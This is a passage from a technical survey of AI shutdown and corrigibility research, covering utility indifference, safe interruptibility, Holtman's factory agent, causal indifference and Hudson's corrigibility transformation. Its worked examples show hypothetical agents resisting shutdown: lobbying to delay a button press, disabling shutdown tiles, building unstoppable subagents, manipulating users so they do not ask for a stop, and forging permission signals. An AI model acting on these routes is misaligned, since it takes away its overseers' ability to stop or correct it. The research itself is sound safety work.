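| Fixed code, but a detour avoids the button | Takes the detour | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for stopping | Stops, but so does a sound system | 0 |
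| The same, with indifference and a detour that costs a little | Stops | Positive |
| The same, with indifference and a detour that pays a little | Takes the detour | Negative |

The proof for the off-switch game assumes that the robot's beliefs about the value of its actions are correct, and in the first row they are not. Carey notes that a wrong prior would do the same damage as a wrong reward function. Under the second design, the person recommends the safe route and orders a shutdown if the system goes the other way. That yields 1 from a sound system and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The third row also drops the assumption that the system can't get round its own button. The system knows about the fixed code and knows that people sometimes press buttons at random, so its only reliable way to avoid a shutdown is to avoid the button.

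The two rows on indifference use a simple version, which gives the system the utility it would have expected from the moment it reached the button. This compensates for the shutdown but not the detour, so the result depends on whether the detour itself raises or lowers the system's utility. Carey thinks a small gain is just as realistic as a small loss, since a system might find another use for the button's hardware or computing time.

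Carey adds that the detour can also stand for a system removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown. Read this way, the last row shows an indifferent system dropping its shutdown behaviour from a subagent for a trivial gain, as Theorem 6 predicts. In the fifth row, the subagent keeps the behaviour, but only because removing it would be a nuisance.

A second version of indifference gives the system as much utility as it could have obtained by avoiding shutdown, including by the detour. This removes the incentive to take the detour, but leaves the system exactly indifferent, so its choice is often undefined. A rule that it should defer to the person in a tie doesn't solve this, because the system would be in a tie whenever it could affect the chance of a shutdown. It would defer all the time, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

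Another of Carey's counterexamples concerns a safety check that Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed. The system follows orders for a trial period, and acts on its own judgement afterwards only if its model has predicted the person's orders accurately. Carey imagines a system that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. The person keeps ordering the good action and the system's predictions all count as correct, so it passes the check and goes on doing the wrong thing. If the good action is shutting down, the system will ignore every order to stop. The check can't detect the mistake because it is in how the system classifies its actions.

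Carey chose the numbers to make faults disastrous, so the games don't show how often real designers would make such errors. They show that learning from people can't replace a button that works when the learning has gone wrong. Carey would like a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and whose code people could verify. Even if its prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong, the system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and "some small incentive" to keep it, which an indifferent agent lacks. Carey thinks the CIRL framework could probably describe a system that meets these conditions, but doesn't construct one.

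### Whether indifference treats only symptoms

A commenter on one of Arbital's pages objects to the whole approach of utility indifference. The commenter saw the point of corrigibility as a kind of intellectual humility that nobody yet knows how to model. Even if the mathematics works out, indifference doesn't attempt to model this humility and deals only with "some of the symptoms". The commenter considers two other routes to a safe switch more natural. One is a sound treatment of uncertainty about values, and the other is for the agent to adopt the user's own preferences about when it should shut down or modify itself. The commenter expects both to work if people can solve the rest of the control problem.

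The first route leads back to assistance games and their difficulties. The second has the advantage of giving the agent a reason to ask even when it has nothing to learn. Suppose being asked is worth 3 to Alice. Even if Rob is sure that the hotel is worth 40, asking first makes the total 43, so Rob asks. Users would presumably also want to be able to stop any machines that the agent builds, so the same preference covers successors.

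But the 3 gained by asking is easily outweighed when a plan has large stakes. If Rob is sure that some permanent change to the climate is worth 1,000 to Alice, and thinks there is a 1% chance that she would wrongly refuse, asking loses an expected 10 and gains 3. Rob also has to learn the preference correctly, and a system with Carey's sign error might conclude that Alice hates being asked.

The charge that indifference treats only symptoms is accurate, since an indifferent agent has no more doubt about its goal than any other maximiser. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the button is for. An agent that stops only when it suspects it is wrong will carry on if it is wrong without realising it, whereas an indifferent agent that still has its safety term will stop even if it is certain that the person pressing the button is mistaken.

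### How each agent loses the stop function

On the construction site, writing a stop function for the cranes reduces the value of normal work by 0.01 units. Suppose a deferring robot believes there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the cranes will start doing something that would lose their owner 1,000 units, and that the owner would notice in time to stop them. The function is then worth 1 unit to the robot, so the robot writes it. An indifferent agent leaves the function out, even if it has the same beliefs and its safety term counts the same loss, because its compensatory term makes up for the loss.

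So the deferring robot does better before anyone presses a button, as long as it has doubts. After a year without accidents, it may estimate the danger at one in a million. A stop function is then worth 0.001, and the robot leaves it out of the next crane. The owner loses little by this if the estimate is right. But if the robot has misunderstood what the owner counts as an accident, the reason it leaves out stop functions is the same error that makes them necessary.

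If the possible loss rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the deferring robot values the function at 0.1 and starts writing it again, while the indifferent agent still leaves it out. But if the deferring robot gives the danger a probability of zero, no increase in the loss will make it write the function.

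## 2016 to 2020: learners that overlook interruption and planners that protect their reward function

The agents described so far predict how a press of the shutdown button would affect their goals. Many real systems instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours those that bring more. Such a learner may have no concept of a shutdown button but can still learn to avoid situations in which people press one.

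*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and someone then has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it receives no reward. Outdoor work therefore yields 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

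"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a learner as safely interruptible if it eventually behaves in the way that would be best with no further interruptions, however often people have interrupted it before. The paper treats an interruption as a temporary change in the learner's own behaviour, during which a fixed rule, such as "stand still", picks its actions.

### One update step

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Each keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards a target:

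Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, while Sarsa uses the action the learner actually takes next.

Orseau and Armstrong's proof about Sarsa uses an example with two states, which can be pictured as a storeroom and a yard. Staying in the storeroom earns 0.9 per step. Going to the yard earns 1, and so does each step of work there, but people may force the robot to take an action in the yard that earns nothing. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the table already holds the correct values for a robot that nobody interrupts. Going to the yard and working there are then each worth 2, staying in the storeroom for one more step is worth 1.9, and the forced action is worth 1.

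The robot goes to the yard, earns 1, and someone interrupts it. The Q-learner's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so its estimate for going to the yard doesn't change. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If Sarsa moves its estimate halfway to the target, the estimate for going to the yard drops from 2 to 1.75. This is less than the 1.9 for staying, so the Sarsa robot now prefers the room, where nobody interrupts it.

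The Q-learner's table still shows a low value for the forced action, but this doesn't lower the value of the yard. According to Arbital, Q-learning assumes that the learner will always take the best action, so its value estimates can't account for interruptions. Sarsa needs only a small change to have the same property. After an interruption, the altered version calculates its target from an action its own policy would have picked instead of the forced one.

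The proofs require the learner to keep trying every action in every state, which it can't do where a button press always takes effect. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let a press take effect only with a probability that rises towards 1 over time. Under one of their schedules, with its constant set to 1, after a million steps about 7% of presses would still do nothing. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but slows learning.

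They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised learner that no real computer could run, but that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They present this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown, and it does show that great learning ability isn't enough to produce resistance. But this learner plans as if its own policy will always be in control, so it isn't the kind of agent Soares and colleagues were worried about.

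### Why successors fall outside the result

As noted on Arbital, Orseau and Armstrong assume a learner that does not reflect on or modify itself. Their result therefore covers tampering with the switch, but not whether the agent has an incentive to keep the switch. People stop the learner by overriding its actions, so it has no safety term to preserve.

The override also applies only to the learner's own actions. Suppose a Q-learner can build a helper with or without a stop function. Either kind earns the learner 1 per step while running, but people stop the stoppable kind half the time. The learner treats the lost output as a fact about the world, like a drop in demand. It learns that stoppable helpers earn 0.5 per step on average and unstoppable ones earn 1, so it builds the unstoppable kind. Q-learning doesn't prevent this, because the interruption now lowers the reward r itself.

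*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to groups of learners that people can interrupt separately. It covers learners already in the system but gives them no reason to make new machines interruptible.

Orseau and Armstrong also point out that a learner that overlooks interruptions won't prepare for them, even when it should. If people interrupt a robot every night at two o'clock, for example, it should get its work into a safe state beforehand. They suggest that scheduled interruptions may need "a completely different solution".

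### When indifference and ignorance are the same

The agent in the 2015 paper has accurate beliefs about the button but plans as if nobody will press it. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove that, under one condition, an agent that is indifferent to an event behaves the same as one that believes the event is impossible.

Let Z be an event that the agent can't influence. An agent that believes Z is impossible ranks its actions by E[R | no Z], the reward it expects without Z. An agent with accurate beliefs that always receives a fixed reward c when Z happens ranks them by

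P(Z) · c + P(no Z) · E[R | no Z].

The agent can't change P(Z), so only the last factor differs between actions, and both agents rank the actions in the same order. Suppose P(Z) is 0.9, c is 7, and two actions are worth 10 and 8 without Z. The accurate agent values them at 7.3 and 7.1, while the other agent compares 10 with 8, so both pick the first action.

The equivalence fails if the agent can influence Z. Suppose a third action cuts the probability of Z to 0.1 but is worth only 7 with Z and 9 without it. The accurate agent values this action at 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.8 and picks it, while the agent that ignores Z still prefers the action worth 10. An agent can usually influence its shutdown button, so the adjustment term has to vary with its actions.

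Armstrong and O'Rourke also return to the 2014 formula for switching an agent from one goal to another. They concede that its corrective reward "isn't stable", because an agent that deleted the correction would neither gain nor lose. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected reward under the new goal, say 99%. The remaining 1% gives the agent a reason to care about the new goal. This suits their setting, where the switch happens at a fixed time. If a button triggered the switch, the agent would gain that 1% from a press and so have a weak incentive to cause one.

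### Holtman's reward function

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman (2020) returned to agents that plan and that model their own shutdown button. He attributes part of the negative result of 2015 to how Soares and colleagues modelled the agent. Their agent's utility function lies outside the simulated world, where nothing can change it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman makes the reward function part of the world, so his agent has the same reason to protect it as any maximiser has to protect its goal.

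Holtman's running example is a car factory that operates for 25 time steps. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby people to press a "stop petrol cars" button earlier or later. If it doesn't lobby, they press the button after step six. Before the press, the agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car (R_N). After the press, the reward for a petrol car drops to −2 and the reward for an electric car stays at 1 (R_S).

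The agent's full reward at each step is:

- R_N + g before the press;
- R_S + f in the step right after the press;
- R_S from then on.

The term g is an added penalty, which is zero in the simplest version. The term f is the balancing term:

f = V(R_N + g) − V(R_S),

where V(R) is the total reward that an agent pursuing R would collect from that moment on. It does the same job as the adjustment term from 2015, but its two parts depend on the state of the world at the time of the press. They are not averages over the cases with and without a press.

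The simulations discount later rewards, but this example omits discounting to keep the sums simple. After the button press, 19 steps remain. The agent would have earned 19 × 20 = 380 from petrol cars under R_N, and it earns 19 × 10 = 190 from electric cars under R_S. The term f adds the difference, 380 − 190 = 190, so the agent gets 380 in total, the same as if nobody had pressed the button.

### What the agents do in the factory

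The baseline agent, which lacks f, gains 10 for each step of delay and loses 2 for each act of lobbying, so it lobbies whenever it has any power to do so. If one act of lobbying delays the press by five steps, the agent lobbies once every five steps and people never press the button. With f, the agent doesn't lobby at any level of power that Holtman reports. It makes petrol cars for six steps and electric cars for the other 19.

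Holtman also simulates the arm that presses the button when the agent loses a bet. The bet either doubles one step's production or reduces it to zero. An agent with the 2015 formula takes the bet even when its chance of winning is only 0.3. Holtman's agent takes it only when the chance is 0.5 or above, where the bet does not lower expected production. It is still indifferent to building the arm if the arm uses no resources.

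A small effect on production can easily end this kind of indifference. The agent leaves the button alone if disabling it reduces production in that step by 1%, but may disable it if doing so raises production by 1%. Holtman proposes making tampering take more effort, for example by having a remote centre send regular signed messages that permit the agent to continue. The agent would then have to forge the messages to get round the button.

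The agent also invests in equipment that it can predict it will never use. At step six, it will halt production to expand the petrol line, although it can predict that people are about to press the button. A follow-up paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares the agent to a government agency that keeps awarding solar-panel grants until the day the policy changes, even if its staff know that the grants are failing.

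### Why the agent protects the shutdown goal

Suppose the agent could alter R_S before the press so that petrol cars earn 1.5 after it. Its successor would then go on making petrol cars. The agent still judges the results by the original R_S, under which 19 steps of petrol cars score −380.

The balancing term doesn't make up for this loss. V(R_S) is the score of an agent that still has the original R_S, so f stays at 190. After a press, the total is −380 + 190 = −190, compared with 380 if the agent leaves R_S alone. The agent therefore refuses to make the change. It is indifferent to changes that don't affect behaviour, such as raising the reward for petrol cars to 0.5, because electric cars would still earn more.

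This resembles the payment in the London example that was calculated on the assumption that Bob could hear the signal. It is also how Holtman's agent is meant to meet the part of requirement 4 about rewritten versions of itself. R_S affects what the agent does before the button is pressed, because losing R_S would lower the agent's score after a press.

Holtman's proof compares two actions that differ only in whether they alter R_S, and it assumes some chance of a button press. It shows that the agent prefers to keep R_S, but not how much it would give up to do so. In the factory, altering R_S loses 570 if the button is pressed. An agent that puts the chance of a press at one in a thousand would therefore accept the alteration for any gain above 0.57.

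### Why balancing needs a penalty as well

The balancing term assumes that R_S is intact but uses the actual state of the rest of the world. In another simulation, the agent can build a second assembly line that makes ten petrol cars per step. A sub-agent runs the line, and the agent can build it with or without a stop function for the same resources.

With both lines running, R_N would give 19 × 40 = 760 after step six. If the new line can't stop, it loses 20 per step under R_S while the main line earns 10, so V(R_S) is −190 and f is 950. If the new line can stop, it makes petrol cars for one more step while the signal gets through, so V(R_S) is 170 and f is 590. V(R_S) + f is 760 either way, so the agent is indifferent between the two lines. If the stop function took any resources, the agent would leave it out, as Theorem 6 predicts.

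This is why Holtman adds g. It subtracts 10,000 from the agent's reward in any step before the press when V(R_S) is below a threshold, set at 5 in the simulations. In effect, the agent is penalised whenever it couldn't start following R_S at that moment with some success. It couldn't do so with an unstoppable petrol line running, so it builds the line that can be stopped. The same penalty counts in the first part of f, so the agent can't escape it by getting someone to press the button.

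Holtman also tests whether the agent will do maintenance. A fault will disable electric car production at step ten unless the agent gives up one car at step three to prevent it.

| Design | Lobbies to delay the press | Prevents the fault | Second line it builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Yes | Yes | Stoppable |
| Balancing term only | No | No | Either |
| Balancing term and penalty | No | Yes | Stoppable |

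Multiplying the balancing term by 0.9 also makes the agent build the stoppable line, but it then lobbies a little to delay the press.

The penalty applies however unlikely a press is, which makes it better than relying on the agent to avoid losing score after a press. But it only sets a minimum for V(R_S), so the agent would let V(R_S) fall from 190 to 6 if that allowed it to make one more petrol car. The penalty also doesn't detect the loss of R_S itself, since V(R_S) is calculated as if the agent still has R_S. The agent needs the balancing term to protect its shutdown goal and the penalty to protect its means of carrying out that goal.

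With the penalty, the agent's behaviour before a press no longer exactly matches that of an R_N maximiser. Holtman accepts this as an exception to requirement 5, which is a reasonable way to resolve the conflict between requirements 4 and 5.

But Requirement 4 covers every sub-agent, and R_S counts only finished cars. If a sub-agent makes petrol engines, its output never lowers V(R_S), so none of these designs gives the agent a reason to make it stoppable. Holtman considers extending the penalty to all unstoppable sub-agents, but that brings back the problem of defining a sub-agent. For example, the agent might subsidise a hobby club where people build engines for fun. It isn't clear whether the agent should disband the club after the button is pressed, or stop its members from starting another with their own money.

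The proof deals with Theorem 6 where the agent might rewrite its own goal, and the penalty deals with it where R_S measures the harm a sub-agent does. For all other sub-agents, Holtman assumes that an advanced agent will want to be able to stop them anyway, because it can't be sure which tasks it will need done later. This assumption is plausible for an agent whose plans change, but weak for one with a long, settled task. An agent may also keep control of its sub-agents for its own purposes without ensuring they stop when people press the button. The follow-up paper still lists sub-agents without a stop button among the remaining concerns.

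### What the environment has to be like

The proof that the agent follows R_N + g before a press and R_S after it depends on three conditions:

- **C1.** In every situation, the action the agent picks as best leaves its reward function untouched.
- **C2.** The reward functions give the same events the same score, whichever function the agent is running.
- **C3.** The same action has the same effects on the world, whichever function is stored in the agent.

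C2 is easy to satisfy, but C1 is much more demanding because it assumes that the agent can always keep its reward function and never has a better option. Holtman illustrates this with two imaginary animals. The Unstoppable Weasel chews through the agent's wiring whatever the agent does, so no agent can be corrigible in its world. The Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its balancing term. In the simulation, the agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying.

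A further penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the Cat's price to 5,006 cars. But a very large penalty could lead the agent to devote many resources to defences against unlikely events such as meteorite strikes. It would also make extortion easier, since the agent would hand over two cars to anyone who made a barely credible threat to alter its reward function.

If C3 fails, the agent can inflate its own compensation. For example, it can build a device that reads its memory and sabotages electric car production if the memory contains only R_S. The real agent always stores the full combined function, so the device never goes off. But V(R_S) is calculated for an agent that stores only R_S, whose production the device would sabotage. V(R_S) therefore falls and f rises, so the agent lobbies for an earlier button press to receive the larger compensation. Holtman corrects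 this with a new version of f, which calculates both parts as if the full function were still in memory. The proof for that version needs only a form of C1.

### Lobbying for other reasons

The follow-up paper describes an agent that meets all these requirements and still lobbies. Instead of a button, the agent has a terminal through which people can upload a new reward function. The paper also assumes that if the factory keeps making petrol cars for three steps after people have told it to switch, they will think it is faulty and wreck its petrol machinery.

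The real agent switches to electric cars as soon as it gets the update, so nobody attacks the factory. But the first part of the balancing term depends on what an agent that ignored the update would earn, and people would attack that agent's factory. With 19 steps left, it would earn 3 × 20 from petrol cars and then 16 × 10 from electric ones, or 220 instead of the 380 it would earn if nobody attacked. The balancing term is then too small to offset what the real agent could earn from petrol cars by delaying the update, so the agent has a reason to lobby.

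In the simulations, the agent lobbies when each act of lobbying delays a decision by 0.4 to 0.8 steps. Below that range, lobbying achieves too little to be worthwhile. Above it, the imagined agent could hold off the attack by lobbying after the update, so the real agent gains little by delaying the update. Holtman finds it encouraging that the incentive disappears as the agent becomes more powerful. But an agent that gained influence gradually would pass through the range in which it lobbies.

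## 2023 to 2025: counterfactual versions that keep the safety term in the calculation

The term f cancels the safety term because it offsets whatever the agent loses under U_S. Causal indifference omits f. Instead, the agent scores its plans in two imagined cases, one in which something outside its control presses the button and one in which something keeps the button unpressed. A plan that leaves the agent unable to stop scores badly in the first case, and nothing offsets the loss.

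### Learning of a press and supposing one

Someone who hears a smoke alarm has reason to think there is a fire. But if they set it off with the test button, they learn nothing about fire from the noise, because smoke didn't cause it.

An agent can reason about a shutdown button in either way. In the example where an arm presses the button if a coin lands tails, the causes run like this:

coin and first action → press → second action → outcome

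The coin and the first action also affect the outcome directly. An agent that learns the button is unpressed can reason backwards along the first arrow. If it has built the arm, no press means the coin landed heads, so building the arm looks like a way to get heads. An agent that instead supposes an outside intervention keeps the button unpressed, written do(no press), deletes the first arrow and leaves everything else alone. The coin is then as likely to land tails as before, and building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching the toss, so the agent has no reason to prefer building it.

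### Causal indifference on the construction site

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, credit causal indifference to work by Jessica Taylor from 2016. The agent picks the plan with the highest value of

q · E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | do(press)],

where q is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Carey and Everitt's own formula weights the two goals equally.

The post *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a way to get the same effect with a hidden three-sided die. The die very rarely triggers a mechanism that blocks the button, equally rarely triggers one that presses it, and otherwise leaves the button working normally. The agent's utility counts only the cases in which a mechanism acts, and in those cases pushing or guarding the button makes no difference. The agent is a variant of the utility-indifferent one when q is close to 1, and it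 follows Olah and Taylor's rule when q equals the real chance of a press.

With equal weights, the construction machinery scores as follows:

| Machines | U_N, supposing no press | U_S, supposing a press | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop function | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Without one | 100.01 | −1,000,000 | about −500,000 |

The causally indifferent agent writes the stop function. An agent with the plain switch gets the same totals when the chance of a press is 0.5, but it would give up almost half its normal work to prevent a press. The causally indifferent agent would give up nothing, because its weights stay at one half whatever it does. If it spent 1 unit of normal work on making a press less likely, its total would fall from 50 to 49.5. It also writes the stop function when it is almost certain that nobody will press the button, so a faulty belief about the button doesn't make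 it neglect the function.

This approach requires the designers to choose q and the scale of U_S. Together these set how much normal work the agent gives up for each unit of U_S, as w did in the compromise N + w · S. Suppose a precaution raises U_S by 10 if there is a press and lowers U_N by 8 if there isn't. With equal weights, the agent takes the precaution even if the real chance of a press is one in a thousand. On average, the precaution then loses about 8 units of normal work and gains a hundredth of a unit of U_S. Multiplying every U_S score by 1,000 doesn't change which shutdowns count as good, but it makes the agent inspect the machinery for hidden faults six times instead of three.

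The agent also keeps the two faults that Carey described. It makes bad bets about the button, and it has reason to resist people who would dismantle it if the button failed. *Two problems* adds that it might resist by manipulating people psychologically, which bears directly on requirement 2. Suppose that, under do(no press), people would push the dead button half the time and then end all normal work with bombs. The agent expects 50 from normal work if it does nothing, but 95 if it can use 5 units to persuade people never to want to stop it. The same persuasion would keep people from pressing a button that works. Telling people not to use bombs might remove the incentive, but the post calls this brittle and unrealistic.

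Whether the agent maintains the button depends on which event the designers use do(press) to represent. If it represents the button going down, a corroded wire behind the button could keep the agent from stopping, so the agent has a reason to mend the wire. If it represents the signal having already arrived, the wire's condition has no effect on the outcome in the causal diagram, so the agent ignores it.

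### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt wanted a definition of human control that people could check from an agent's behaviour, without knowing its goals or intentions. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could steer the conversation so that a user never asks it to stop, or open a new window after the user does.

They call an agent's policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

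- Obedience: if a request to shut down comes from outside, the agent and all its subagents are certain to shut down.
- Vigilance: the person asks for shutdown whenever the information they have implies that they would be better off with the agent stopped.
- Caution: shutting the agent down leaves the person no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of 0.

Without the third condition, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a well-informed person would never ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions gives the person an expected utility of at least 0. This still allows some manipulation. For instance, an agent might cure cancer and also manipulate someone into giving it more computing power, as long as the person gains overall.

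A weaker form of the definition keeps vigilance and caution but requires only that the agent never ignore a request it actually receives. An agent whose cranes can't stop would meet this definition if nobody asked it to stop them. Full obedience also covers requests that nobody makes, which matters when people change their minds. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It shuts down when it should, but a user who wanted it to obey would have no control over it.

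Proposition 16 in their paper gives conditions under which utility indifference achieves the weak form. The safety term takes away k units if the agent fails to shut down after a request, and k has to be large enough. In addition:

1. Every first action that is best for U_N, given no request, must leave the person vigilant.
2. After every such action, the agent must still be able to shut down when someone asks.
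3. Both a request and no request must always be possible.
4. Shutting down must never leave the person below 0 on average, whatever the agent has done.

The second condition assumes that the problem in Theorem 6 doesn't arise. On the construction site, the best first action for U_N is to leave out the stop function, and after that the agent can't shut everything down. The proposition therefore doesn't cover the case that worried Soares and colleagues.

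For causal indifference, Carey and Everitt prove that a large enough k gives the full form under weaker conditions (Proposition 17). The agent only needs to have some plan that would let it obey, and the safety term gives it a reason to choose that plan. The proof still assumes that the plans the agent prefers are cautious and leave the person vigilant.

Obedience in this sense requires certainty, which is hard to get with real machinery. If no number of inspections can rule out a hidden fault, the only fully obedient plan is to build no machines, and a large enough k would make the agent choose that plan. Designers who want a building will have to accept a smaller k and some risk.

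### The incentive to inform people

One of Carey and Everitt's counterexamples defeats both kinds of indifference. A user is equally likely to want a system to continue or to stop. The user asks for what they want unless the system manipulates them, in which case a user who wants it to stop fails to ask half the time. The system also gets a little U_N from the manipulation itself, as a chatbot might if flattery kept people talking.

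Both indifferent systems manipulate the user and then obey whatever request they receive. They manipulate the user because it raises U_N a little and they lose nothing by leaving the user misinformed, not to avoid shutdown.

Suppose continuing is worth 1 to a user who wants it and −3 to one who doesn't. Without manipulation, the user's average is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, because the system stops whenever it should. With manipulation, a quarter of users want the system to stop but don't ask, so the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = −0.25. Carey and Everitt report this average, which is worse than the result of shutting the system down at the start.

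On their account, a causally indifferent agent prepares to obey a request but has no reason to tell people what they would need to know to make one. On the construction site, it would write the stop function for the cranes, but if the site manager were about to block a fire exit, it wouldn't give up even a minute of normal work to warn them.

Carey and Everitt suggest imposing the three conditions directly, so that the agent maximises its reward only among plans that satisfy them. They acknowledge that vigilance and caution depend on the person's true utility function, and that designers who could write that function down could simply have the agent maximise it.

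Causal indifference does well on requirement 3, since the agent gains nothing by causing a press. It meets requirement 4 if U_S counts the harm an unstoppable successor would do and is weighted heavily enough. On requirement 2, it removes the direct reason to block the button but leaves reasons to manipulate the people who would press it. It meets requirement 5 only loosely, because the agent accepts bad bets and gives up normal work to prepare for a press.

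### Two subagents with a veto

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), a LessWrong post, splits the two suppositions between two subagents inside one AI. The first maximises U_N and plans as if the button will stay unpressed whatever anyone does. The second maximises U_S and plans as if a press is certain. If either subagent vetoes an action, the AI takes a default action instead. The subagents can bargain and make binding contracts.

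The post makes three claims for this design. The first is that the subagents will bet all their influence on whether the button is pressed. Each plans as if it can't be wrong about the button, so it is willing to hand over full control if it is wrong. Once the state of the button is known, the AI therefore follows U_N if nobody pressed it and U_S if somebody did.

Second, the AI's first action has to be at least as good as the default for both subagents. Suppose the default is to build nothing, which scores 0 under both goals. Machines without a stop function score −1,000,000 under U_S, so the second subagent vetoes them. The veto doesn't depend on the scale of U_S, because the subagent compares U_S scores only with one another, so designers don't need to decide how many units of normal work a stop function is worth.

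Third, the AI won't manipulate the button, because both subagents plan as if nothing could affect it. The post makes this claim least confidently, since bets with outsiders who hold ordinary beliefs about the button might give the AI some reason to influence it.

Doing nothing seems the safest default, but it lets the second subagent veto every other action if none scores higher under U_S. Even a small risk can cause this. If the machinery has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault that would keep it from stopping, it scores −1,000 on average under U_S. Inspections would bring that score closer to 0 but never to 0, so the subagent would keep vetoing and the AI would never build anything. The post accepts that some action must be able to score higher than the default under U_S.

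If the second subagent can gain something, the two have to divide the gains. The post doesn't settle how to allocate their bargaining power, but suggests giving most of it to the first subagent. A commenter expects the AI as a whole to behave roughly like a single maximiser, whose probability of a press mostly reflects the subagents' bargaining power. On that view, bargaining power plays the same role as q, and the designers again have to decide how much normal work to give up for U_S.

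One commenter asked whether the veto would rule out long-term investment. For example, an action that loses 1 unit now and earns 10 in every later step looks bad to a subagent that expects shutdown in the next step. The answer was that U_S need not count those units. That is fair if the units are money or materials, but it makes the design of U_S more important, and the post takes U_S as given.

The post also concedes that the AI won't actively maintain the button or protect the people who use it. If its work kills its operators as a side effect, neither subagent objects. One commenter argued that both subagents would want an accurate reading of the button, because they have staked everything on its state. People could spoil the reading by cutting a wire or standing in front of a camera, so the subagents might agree to lock the button in a vault full of sensors, where nobody can reach it.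 This objection seems serious, because the AI would keep itself and its successors responsive to a button that people could no longer press.

For requirement 4, the veto protects better than a weighted sum, because a gain in normal work can't override it unless the second subagent also gains. Both subagents can accept a copy of the AI as long as the copy also responds to the button. The AI meets requirement 3 because it has no reason to cause a press. It meets requirement 2 only if shutting people out of the room doesn't count as preventing a press. The AI is most likely to fail requirement 5, since an AI that always falls back on its default does no normal work.

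### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's corrigibility transformation, described in a post before the paper came out in October 2025, lets the agent refuse to shut down but rewards it for not refusing. It applies to changes of goal as well as to shutdown, and Hudson calls both "updates". The designers choose the channels through which people can send updates, and the agent may still resist changes that arrive any other way.

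The new goal has three parts. First, the agent can refuse any update for free, so it has no reason to spend anything on disabling the button. Second, it cares only about a single reward, which it receives after choosing an action but before carrying it out. That reward is the long-run total that the original goal would expect from the action if the agent refused updates. The agent gets this amount whether it refuses or accepts. Third, it gets a fixed bonus, δ, for accepting. If Q(a, refuse) stands for the predicted total from action a with a refusal, then

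reward = Q(a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates,

reward = Q(a, refuse) if it refuses them.

In Hudson's grid example, the agent can go straight to the target or first take a detour to disable the shutdown tile. Suppose the tile sends a signal nine times out of ten, and the target starts out worth 32 and loses 5% of its value with each step. The direct route takes 10 steps, the detour takes 14, and the bonus is 8.

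| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct route, accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Detour, refuse | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Detour, accept | 15.6 | 23.6 |

If designers only removed the option to refuse, the original goal would favour the detour. Under the new goal, the agent walks straight to the target and shuts down if it receives a signal. It has no reason to trigger a signal, because it gets the bonus for being willing to shut down, whether or not a signal comes.

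Like utility indifference, this method has the agent plan for a case in which shutdown doesn't happen. But the agent imagines its own refusal, which doesn't depend on how the coin landed. A press after tails would have no effect if the agent refused it, so the arm is still worth only 5.

### What the agent has to predict

The agent looks ahead only to its next reward, but something has to predict the long-run totals. In a neural network, Hudson has a second output make these predictions, using the same information as the part that chooses actions. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson's less formal account, adds that the agent has to refuse some updates during training to learn what refusal leads to. Hudson conjectures that such refusals could become increasingly rare.

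A mistaken prediction doesn't affect the bonus, so the agent still prefers accepting to refusing, but it may choose the wrong action. In the example, if it overestimates the detour by more than 3.6, it will disable the tile, so the signal can no longer come, and then declare itself willing to accept the signal.

The method also assumes that the agent chooses actions for what they cause rather than what they are evidence of. Hudson expects ordinary training to produce such agents but knows of no reliable way to ensure it. A reader replied that language models can adopt other decision theories, and that trained agents may not pursue their reward. Hudson answered that agents without goals have less reason to resist updates, and that training would still reward accepting them every time.

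Within these assumptions, the transformation meets requirements 2 and 3 if they are read as statements about incentives. It also meets requirement 5 closely, since the agent takes the actions that the original goal would favour if it could refuse without losing anything. The transformation doesn't prevent disruption that serves some other purpose, so the agent disables the button if that speeds up normal work, as Holtman's agent may. Hudson accepts that the agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and wants disrupting the update channels to take at least a little effort.

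### The experiments

Hudson's first experiment uses a grid with two shutdown tiles, only one of which is an approved channel. The agent should disable the other tile and accept a signal from the approved one. Hudson trained each design 64 times. With both tiles active at the start, the results were:

| Design | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the approved tile |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6% | 11% |
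| Small reward for shutting down | 6% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 11% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 63% |
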